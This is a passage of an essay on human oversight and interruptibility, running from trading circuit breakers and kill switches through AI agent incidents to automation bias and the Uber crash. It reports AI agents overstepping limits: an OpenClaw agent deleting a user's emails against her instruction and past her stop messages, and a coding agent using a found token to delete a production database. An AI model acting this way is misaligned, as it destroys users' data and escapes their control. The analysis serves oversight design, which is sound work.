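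The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, studied trades and quotes around the four halts of March 2020. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, the opposite of the magnet effect, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation has an interest in this result, and the four halts are a poor test of the magnet effect. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, so hardly anyone had time to react as it approached.

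Both sides may be right about different designs. The first two US thresholds are six percentage points apart, compared with two in China, and a US investor who misses the chance to sell before the first halt can usually sell 15 minutes later. The working group also decided against lowering the first threshold to 5 per cent, partly because of the industry's earlier experience with thresholds that were too low.

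### Knight Capital

A market-wide circuit breaker does not help when one firm's computer malfunctions on an otherwise ordinary day. This happened on 1 August 2012 to Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the malfunction in detail.

Knight used an automated router to split large orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. It might split an order for 1,000 shares into ten orders for 100. A counter would stop the router once it had bought all 1,000. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, originally included such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

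In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

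An internal system at Knight began emailing staff at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, and had sent 97 emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept buying or selling because no counter stopped it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but it did not send this information to the router.

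Senior staff soon saw a large position growing in an account that Knight used for trades it couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

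Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router continued to trade. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This was a reasonable step because the new code had gone live that morning, but it left the old code, Power Peg, to respond to the same flag on those servers, and more orders then triggered that code.

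Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the router. In that time, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, mostly shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Outside investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

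A kill switch would have helped Knight only if somebody had used it early. It cancels waiting orders but can't undo trades, and Knight's orders were executing almost immediately. After the router stopped, Knight still had to unwind more than $6 billion in unwanted positions. The firm therefore most needed a rule about when to disconnect. The SEC said Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on this. Without it, they tried to find the cause first, as engineers usually do with a fault.

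### The market access rule

The SEC had already adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. Brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges, whether they trade for customers or for themselves.

The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers to have controls that check orders before they reach the market, but it doesn't mention a kill switch. The controls must be "reasonably designed" to block duplicate orders, orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

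Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they entered the router. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate controls on orders leaving the router, such as a comparison of outgoing orders with incoming ones. This comparison would have caught the fault quickly, because the router was sending out vastly more orders than it received. Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders automatically, although it had already built automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

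Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Later that year one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, apparently because of an unnoticed drafting error.

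Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC announced it as the first case brought under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost, so fear of a fine probably adds little to a firm's reasons for avoiding such an accident. Detailed requirements, and inspections to check them, may do more than fines to help a firm that wrongly believes it is safe.

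### The EU's kill function

EU law explicitly requires investment firms that trade with algorithms to have a kill switch. Under Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, on any or all of the trading venues it uses. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients.

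The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so that it can stop one faulty algorithm and leave the rest running. This information would have helped Knight's staff on the morning of 1 August.

Another article of the Regulation requires that compliance staff either have direct access to the kill function or always be able to contact someone who does. Compliance staff don't earn money from the trades, so they have less reason to wait and see whether a problem goes away. A separate regulation requires trading venues to have a kill function too, which they can use if a firm is technically unable to cancel its own orders.

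*Kill functionality* (July 2017), from the EU's markets regulator ESMA, allows a firm to combine switches and procedures instead of connecting one button to all its systems, as long as a single decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset of them. This gives firms with old or separate systems a realistic way to comply, but a procedure that involves several switches is slower and easier to get wrong than one button.

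ESMA also recommends gradual procedures where a firm does have a single button, to limit the risk of disorderly markets. Some firms act as market makers, continuously offering to buy and sell. If a large one cancels all its orders at once, other traders may find nobody to trade with. The firm may also have completed only one of two offsetting trades, and cancelling the second would leave it exposed to losses on the first.

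Britain kept Article 12 in its own law when it left the EU.

### The withdrawal of Regulation AT

The CFTC tried to introduce a similar duty for US futures markets in December 2015. Its proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) would have required firms that traded by algorithm to have a kill switch. National Law Review's *CFTC Proposes Algorithmic Trading Regulations* describes the switch as a system that could immediately disengage the algorithms, cancel some or all waiting orders and prevent new ones. The proposal also included limits on the price, size and frequency of orders.

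The CFTC voted three to two in June 2020 to withdraw the proposal. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the industry had objected in particular to requirements that some trading firms register with the regulator although they held no customers' money, that they hand over their source code on request without a subpoena, and that everyone use particular controls. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, said the last requirement would have kept a list drawn up in 2015 in place while markets and computers changed.

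None of these objections is to kill switches themselves. Some exchanges already offered them to their members, and the CFTC could have kept the kill switch requirement while dropping the demand for source code. Instead, in December 2020, it adopted three broad principles for exchanges. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading, must apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Exchanges decide whether meeting these principles requires a kill switch.

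Brian Quintenz, a commissioner in the majority, argued that self-interest gave exchanges and trading firms enough reason to control these risks. Rostin Behnam, who voted against, cited the flash crash and Knight. He also cited a case from autumn 2019, when the volume of data from trading in one type of interest-rate future reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange increased its penalties and began cutting off repeat offenders, but Behnam argued that requiring limits on messages could have prevented the problem.

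Knight is a difficult case for relying on either self-interest or binding rules. Hardly any firm has had a stronger financial reason to control its router, yet it failed to. A binding rule also required many of the controls Knight lacked, but the rule mainly gave the SEC grounds to punish the firm afterwards.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Nobody stopped Knight's automated system in time. At Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022, automated controls were meant to stop a person's error, but the person overrode the ones that could be overridden. *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reconstructs the error.

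A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the basket contained 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked the total in a field that normally showed the basket's value, but its data feed was down, so the system used a price of minus one and displayed minus 58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million, and the minus sign was no surprise for a sale.

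At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, but most concerned soft blocks, the only kind a trader can override. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and did not have to read the whole list first. The trader chose to override them, then clicked "OK" on another box that showed a total of about $196 billion.

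By then, the hard blocks had removed orders worth $248 billion, and missing data and closed markets had stopped another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that sold in small pieces over the day. Other automatic controls suspended most of these orders when prices fell or orders came too fast. Even so, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. One index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent from its previous close within five minutes.

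Citigroup staff saw the market fall before they knew their own firm was involved. The team that normally watched the bank's internal orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Instead, it called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team emailed the covering desk at 9:31 and followed up four hours later after getting no reply.

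The trader noticed the mistake at 9:07, while looking at a different screen, and cancelled the basket at 9:10 after several attempts. British law already required firms to be able to cancel their orders immediately, but nobody knew about the mistake for the first 11 minutes. The firm lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss, largely because automatic controls had stopped most of the basket and the algorithm was selling the rest slowly.

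The trader ignored 711 warnings, but the box displaying them made them hard to use. The one soft warning about the size of the whole basket gave no figure because of the missing data. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large British banks, says traders could click through such alerts "with ease". A trader who regularly dismisses harmless warnings is unlikely to spot an unusual one among hundreds. But the final box showed $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and a careful reader would have caught it.

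Both regulators put more weight on the lack of a hard block. Since 2013, Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had been unable to send a basket above a set total value. The London desk had no such block, which would have kept the error from reaching the market. In March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, the bank had also raised the price move needed to suspend trading in a stock from 5 to 15 per cent. It did not review that threshold until after the accident.

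A bank can't make every warning a hard block, because customers sometimes place very large orders. One solution is to let someone other than the trader release a blocked order, so that an override is still available but not to the person most likely to have made the mistake. This takes time, which matters when prices are moving, so it makes most sense for orders far outside a desk's usual range.

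The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million. Within two weeks of the error, the bank had restored the 5 per cent threshold, cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million, and introduced a hard block on baskets above $4 billion in London. The $4 billion threshold is still almost 70 times the size of the intended trade, so catching smaller mistakes may still depend on somebody reading a warning.

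## Watching a system and being able to interrupt it

During Citigroup's accidental share sale, one desk had evidence that something was wrong, but the trader who could stop the sale had not noticed. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that an overseer needs both enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. They warn that without that control, oversight can create an illusion in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot prevent it.

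Observed operation means that people can see what a system does, and interruptible operation means that they can also stop it in time. A system can be interruptible during one step and only observed during another. For example, someone watching an agent write a report and email it to a client can stop the writing halfway, but can't recall the email once it has gone.

Other researchers make similar distinctions. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, treat control as operational work that happens before or during an action, and complain that people often confuse it with oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls oversight "synchronous" when people monitor a system in real time and can intervene immediately. It predicts that later oversight will become more common because it scales better as agents do more on their own. That would leave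 more agents that people can observe but not interrupt. Even someone watching in real time may be too slow to interrupt.

### The timing condition

An interruption comes in time only if:

N + D + R + H < T

N is the time until somebody notices a problem, and D is the time they take to decide to stop the system. R is the time they need to reach the control, and H is the time the system takes to halt once they use it. T is the time until the harm is complete. N and T are both measured from the moment the harmful behaviour begins. The condition extends the comparison behind ISO's light-curtain formula to stops triggered by a person.

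An agent tidying a shared drive might start deleting the wrong files, ten every second. If the user notices after 20 seconds, takes 10 seconds to decide, and needs 60 seconds to reach the computer running the agent, unplugging it stops the agent at once, but by then 90 seconds have passed and the agent has deleted 900 files.

If the drive held 900 files or fewer, she arrived too late to save any. If it held 5,000, T is 500 seconds and she meets the condition easily, but she has still lost 900 files. When harm accumulates like this, meeting the condition only prevents a total loss, and ten more files are lost every second until she intervenes. The harm from sending a confidential document to the wrong person is closer to all or nothing.

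The example is optimistic in two ways. It sets H at zero, but the agent may already have given the file server a list of its next 200 deletions. The server would then keep deleting for another 20 seconds after the user stopped the agent, bringing the total to 1,100 files. The example also assumes that she is near a screen. If she is at lunch for an hour, the agent can delete 36,000 files before she gets back, so a designer who checks the condition only against an attentive user will miss the worst cases.

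### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, described a real case of this kind on 23 February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions by chat message. According to her explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait.

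A Meta AI director noticed that her OpenClaw agent was deleting her emails and tried to stop it from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing, at 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", and by 6:03 she was typing "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old messages, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her later telling the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. She lost hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

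The public evidence comes mainly from Yue's own posts and screenshots, which Krebs on Security (2026) also relied on. Her account is plausible because the screenshots support it and the story is unflattering to someone in her job. It is less clear how many messages she lost permanently. One of the agent's commands referred to trashing the messages, so she may have been able to restore some of them.

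Yue took a few minutes at most to notice the problem and decide to intervene. The term that failed was R, because the control on her phone did not work. She could watch the agent there but could interrupt it only at the Mac mini.

OpenClaw does not treat every chat message as a stop command. The project's current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, lists phrases that abort a run when a user sends them on their own, including "stop", "halt" and all three of the orders Yue typed. By default, other messages sent during a run only steer it, and they take effect at the next break between the model's steps. In a version numbered 24 February, the day after Yue's post, OpenClaw added the stop phrases "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" and allowed exclamation marks after them, though the version's notes do not mention her (OpenClaw, 2026).

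The longer list would probably have helped Yue, but the match is still strict, so "stop deleting my email" would presumably count as steering. This is hard to reconcile with ISO's principle that people should be able to use an emergency stop without thinking about it.

The agent later produced an apology and a promise not to do it again. The promise was no more secure than the original instruction, because both were only text in a conversation that the software could condense. To be reliable, the "ask me first" rule has to be built into the program that holds the email account, which can refuse to delete anything without the user's approval.

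### Changing the terms

The table shows how five changes would affect the invented example, each made on its own.

| Change | What it affects | Time until the halt | Files deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 90 s | 900 |
| An alarm alerts the user after 2 seconds | N | 72 s | 720 |
| A stop control on her phone takes 5 seconds to use | R | 35 s | 350 |
| The agent can delete only one file per second | T | 90 s | 90 |
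| Deleted files stay recoverable for 48 hours | T | 90 s | 900, all recoverable |
| Software halts the agent after 50 deletions | N, D and R | 5 s | 50 |

The alarm helps least here because most of the delay is the walk to the computer. It would help most if the user were out at lunch and it reached her there. A stop control on her phone has to work independently of the conversation with the agent, or she may end up in Yue's position.

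Slowing the system down gives the same person more time to react. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that highly autonomous systems usually run faster than people can react, and suggests reducing the speed or scope of their decisions to match what supervisors can handle. People often use agents for their speed, but the limit doesn't have to cover everything an agent does. The agent in the example could read and sort files at full speed and delete them slowly. Restricting its scope is even simpler. An agent with access to only one folder of 100 files can't delete more than 100, however long the user takes to stop it.

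A delay before irreversible acts is most useful when the harm is too fast for anyone to interrupt. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent did it with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. A stop button would almost certainly have been useless, because the deletion took nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

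Railway already gave customers who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but when a program sent the same command through Railway's programming interface, the data was deleted immediately. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used that interface. On 1 May Railway (2026) announced that it had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, which raised T in the timing condition from seconds to two days. Abdelwahab's rule for such designs is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

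Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered all of the customer's data, so early reports of lost data were probably too pessimistic. PocketOS was still down for about 30 hours. A delay like this protects the data only if somebody notices within the 48 hours, and it doesn't necessarily keep a service running while somebody restores the data.

Some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, are difficult to undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing the agent's work afterwards is not enough where this leaves an unacceptable risk. It recommends confirmation prompts before such actions, undo functions where feasible, and limits that the organisation using the agent can adjust. It also proposes that the software hold back only the risky action and whatever depends on it, while the agent continues with the rest. Waiting for a person would then delay less work, so organisations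 would have less reason to drop the check.

With an automatic trigger, no person has to act in the urgent moment. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that automated overseers may need permission to interrupt agents because these overseers can react much faster than people. For large groups of agents that trade with one another, they propose circuit breakers that start with local measures, such as limiting how often a particular agent can act, and escalate to pausing all non-essential activity.

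In the file example, a person still sets the threshold of 50 deletions and decides whether the agent may resume. But the rule would halt the agent even when the user wants to delete 500 old files, so Tomašev and colleagues want a safe way to resume after an unwarranted halt. The rule also would not stop an agent from deleting one very important file. A period in which deleted files can be recovered would protect that file better than any limit on the number of deletions.

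### Which term failed

The same terms help to sort earlier cases.

| Case | Term | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| La Porte, 2014 | N | Staff took high-pressure alarms for a familiar, harmless fault |
| Citigroup, 2022 | N | The trader took 11 minutes to spot the mistake |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | D | Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading |
| Lion Air Flight 610, 2018 | D | The crew had to diagnose MCAS amid several other warnings |
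| Yue's inbox, 2026 | R | The working control was on another machine |
| Qantas Flight 72, 2008 | H | The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond at first |
| PocketOS, 2026 | T | The deletion took nine seconds |

Most of these cases could go in more than one row of the table. Knight's staff, for example, were slow to decide and had also missed earlier warnings. The table leaves out successes, such as the manual trip at Salem.

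Making a system easier to watch can do little to make it easier to interrupt, and vice versa. A bigger stop button would not have helped at La Porte, nor would a clearer alarm have helped the captain of the Qantas flight.

### Pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing

The 2026 Singapore Consensus's standard for interruptibility requires that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. The Consensus makes whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for undoing its effects. If the standard is taken literally, no agent that can send emails meets it, because nobody can reliably reverse an email. The standard is more useful as a reason to hold such actions back until a person has had a chance to stop them.

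Herrmann separates powers that the Singapore definition groups together. An intervention, in his terms, is always temporary. The automation stays active in the background and resumes the task after a set time, or when the person or the system ends the interruption. An emergency stop ends the process, and somebody has to restart it. He distinguishes both from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. For example, if drivers suspend a braking assistant at every slip road, the manufacturer should probably change the assistant.

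Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they require, and pausing requires the least. Changing a threshold for one case requires predicting the effect, and adjusting several connected processes requires tracking side effects as well. He derived this ranking from a psychological theory of how people plan actions and did not test it on users. But the ranking fits the timing condition, because interventions that take more planning usually take longer to choose.

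Another advantage of pausing is that people can do it before they are sure something is wrong. Someone whose only option is to shut everything down has good reason to investigate first, and D grows while they do. A pause that causes little disruption lets them stop the damage and then investigate.

Temporary interventions suit a system that basically works but is in an unusual situation, such as a self-parking car with children nearby. They work less well for a faulty system. If Yue had paused her agent for five minutes, it might have resumed deleting afterwards, because it would still have lacked her instruction to wait. She needed a stop that lasted until somebody had dealt with the fault.

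Herrmann's proposal and the Singapore definition are hardest to reconcile on who may end an intervention. Herrmann allows for a system that ends an intervention by itself if it could lead to danger. That is reasonable for a parking car if the driver has taken over and is about to hit a wall. It is a poor rule for an agent that people interrupt because they doubt its judgement, and the Singapore ban on tampering is safer in that case.

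The Consensus also tells developers to build stop mechanisms that work outside the agent's own reasoning. OpenClaw still falls short of this, because its help page tells users to end a background process by asking the agent that started it to run the kill command. An agent may also have passed work to other agents, which carry on when the first one halts. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want systems to track every delegated task, so that a stop can reach all of them.

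### What logs and dashboards can do

A log records what a system did and a dashboard displays what it is doing, but neither lets anyone change what the system does. The computer printout at Salem contained evidence of the first failed trip, but did not prevent the restart.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers that show the same difference. In their real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a particular patient. In the systemic layer, a designer monitors the system's performance over many cases and eventually retrains it. In the compliance layer, a hospital's compliance officer can use patient reports to require retraining. Retraining may protect many future patients, but it comes too late for a patient whose scan the system has already misread.

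This slower work needs good records. Tomašev and colleagues propose a tamper-proof log of agents' actions and decisions, so that overseers can trace a harmful outcome through a chain of agents to the decision that caused it. In Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh advise organisations that use agents to secure access to incident records and independent review. An organisation with both could still have nobody who can stop an agent. Passi and Singh separately advise assigning oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

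A means of stopping a system is equally useless if nobody knows when to use it. Herrmann therefore considers review and intervention inseparable. The operators at Three Mile Island had the controls to keep the core covered, but could not see that it needed more water.

People can't watch every step of a fast agent, so much of the monitoring has to be automatic. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends software that monitors an agent in real time and halts it or alerts a person when something looks wrong. The need is greatest when the stakes are high, when actions are irreversible (such as financial transfers, deletions and sent messages), and when the agent can choose its tools freely or has lasting memory. The paper recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, since no single check will catch every kind of failure.

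Partnership on AI cites the experience of safety-critical industries in support, and acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. It also warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm people or miss serious failures. Citigroup's 284 alerts and Knight's 97 emails show how easily a warning can reach a firm without anyone acting on it. Monitoring that can halt the agent without waiting for a person avoids this problem, but causes some unnecessary halts.

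The records that investigators use after an incident can also help stop an agent if software reads them while the agent is running. Users also need the records to undo damage, because someone who wants to restore 900 files has to know which ones the agent deleted.

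## How people use the override they are given

The timing condition can fail even when a stop button is a few steps away, because somebody still has to press it. On 27 February 2026, about a dozen people passed a man trapped in an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, without pressing the stop button.

### The escalator at Davis station

Steven McCluskey, 40, fell at the bottom of a descending escalator shortly before five in the morning. His clothing caught in the steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that a passer-by called 911 about 18 minutes after the fall. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey had no pulse when emergency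 workers arrived, according to Cambridge Day, and he died ten days later.

The button was beside the riders and marked as the law requires. Some of them may have thought McCluskey was asleep or drunk. The two who pulled at him clearly saw that he needed help, but they responded as people usually do to someone who has fallen, and they may never have thought about the machine. Indifference is probably not the whole explanation, because bystanders often step in. Perez cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, although a fight is much easier to recognise as an emergency.

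After the video became public in May, the transit authority, the MBTA, began broadcasting announcements about the stop buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. This time the rider ahead of her pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The woman went to hospital with an injured hand. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes an incident in neighbouring Cambridge in June, when passers-by stopped an escalator that had trapped someone. That person was unhurt.

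These cases are encouraging, but they can't show that the announcements were responsible. People had also learned about the button from news of McCluskey's death, and the July rider was close to the woman when she fell. A station can also rely less on passengers. When a person with a pushcart fell on an escalator at a Washington station, the manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds later, according to WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026).

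### Landing when the rules require a go-around

Airline pilots rarely break off a landing when their airline's rules require it, even though they have training that escalator riders lack and already have the controls in their hands. An approach is stable if the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and set up for landing by a certain height, often 1,000 or 500 feet. If it isn't, the crew is supposed to break off the landing, which is called going around.

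About 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, and crews go around in only about 3 per cent of those, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). At those rates, 400 of every 10,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would go around in 12 of them and land from the other 388. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 5 per cent and calls the problem decades old.

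*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) used surveys of pilots and managers to examine why pilots land from unstable approaches instead of going around. Pilots considered the criteria unrealistic, managers paid little attention to violations, and both groups underestimated the risk. Their own experience gives them little reason to think otherwise, because adverse events are rare even after unstable approaches. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) estimates that landing from an unstable approach makes an adverse event, most often a hard or deep landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely. If such an event followed one stable approach in 10,000, it would follow about one unstable approach in 100 to 125. A pilot who made 300 approaches a year, 12 of them unstable, and always landed would then average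 one event every eight to ten years. The authority reports that landing from unstable approaches is becoming more common.

Some of those landings were reasonable decisions, because going around also carries risk. Crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits, and the Nagoya crash began with an accidental go-around. Blajev and Curtis accept that the existing guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk.

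The estimate that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents overstates what better compliance could achieve. It comes from multiplying the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65 per cent) by the share of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, that a go-around would have avoided (83 per cent). But runway excursions are only one type of landing accident, and just over half of the landing excursions in the same data followed a stable approach.

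### Bainbridge's ironies

Go-arounds are rare as well as risky, so crews get little practice at them outside a simulator. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process partly because they consider its operators unreliable, yet the operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. They have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

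Bainbridge argued that automation makes both monitoring and taking over harder. People are bad at watching something that almost never goes wrong. To take over, they need practised skills and a current understanding of the process, and they lose both when the automation does the work. They also tend to be needed when conditions are unusual, so they need more skill than someone who runs the process by hand every day. Early automated plants could rely on operators who had learned by controlling the process themselves, but the next generation would not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

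Experiments support her point about watching. In work published in 1948, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved once a second around a blank dial and to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. People also miss more when targets are rare. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to find objects in cluttered images, participants missed 7 per cent of targets that appeared in half the images, but 30 per cent of those that appeared in one image in a hundred.

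Automated monitoring aids can make people less attentive. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka and colleagues, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, and some also had an automated aid that pointed out important events. When the aid missed an event, students who had it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system does or advises even when it is wrong.

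In one experiment, a robot guided people during a simulated fire. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just watched it guide somebody badly. Htin uses this result in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* to argue that people trust automation despite contrary evidence. However, participants in a university experiment may reasonably have assumed that nobody would lead them into danger, so the result probably exaggerates how readily people would follow a robot in a real fire.

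### Ten seconds to take over a car

Drivers of automated cars may have only seconds to take back control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) tested 26 people in a simulator at motorway speed. When the car prompted them to take over, with no emergency ahead, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

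A driver who has taken the wheel back from an automated system may still not have full control. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to stabilize their steering.

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets rules for cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane without the driver watching the road. It originally covered speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130. When such a car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it must signal the driver to take over and continue to drive itself in the meantime. The warning must intensify within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops itself, but it must normally wait at least ten seconds after the first signal before it begins to do so. In ten seconds it travels about 167 metres at 60 kilometres an hour and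 about 361 metres at 130.

Ten seconds is far longer than the average takeover time but much shorter than the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed. The automatic stop therefore matters more than the exact number of seconds, because the car doesn't depend on the driver responding in time, although a car stopped in a motorway lane is still in some danger. The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat and awake enough to respond, and to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

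### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 relied on its safety driver to handle emergencies. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and each time lost track of where she had been heading.

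The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid needless emergency stops after false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. The driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

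Htin treats this as an example of people losing attention when they have to monitor a reliable system. That explains some of what happened, but the driver also chose to watch a programme on her phone while responsible for a test car. The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They named her distraction as the probable cause. They also found that Uber had contributed by supervising its drivers poorly and lacking measures against complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had gone from two people per car to one, which removed the colleague most likely to have noticed the phone.

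### Blame without control

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, which reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family. They charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish would call the driver a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where early accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the misleading control room.

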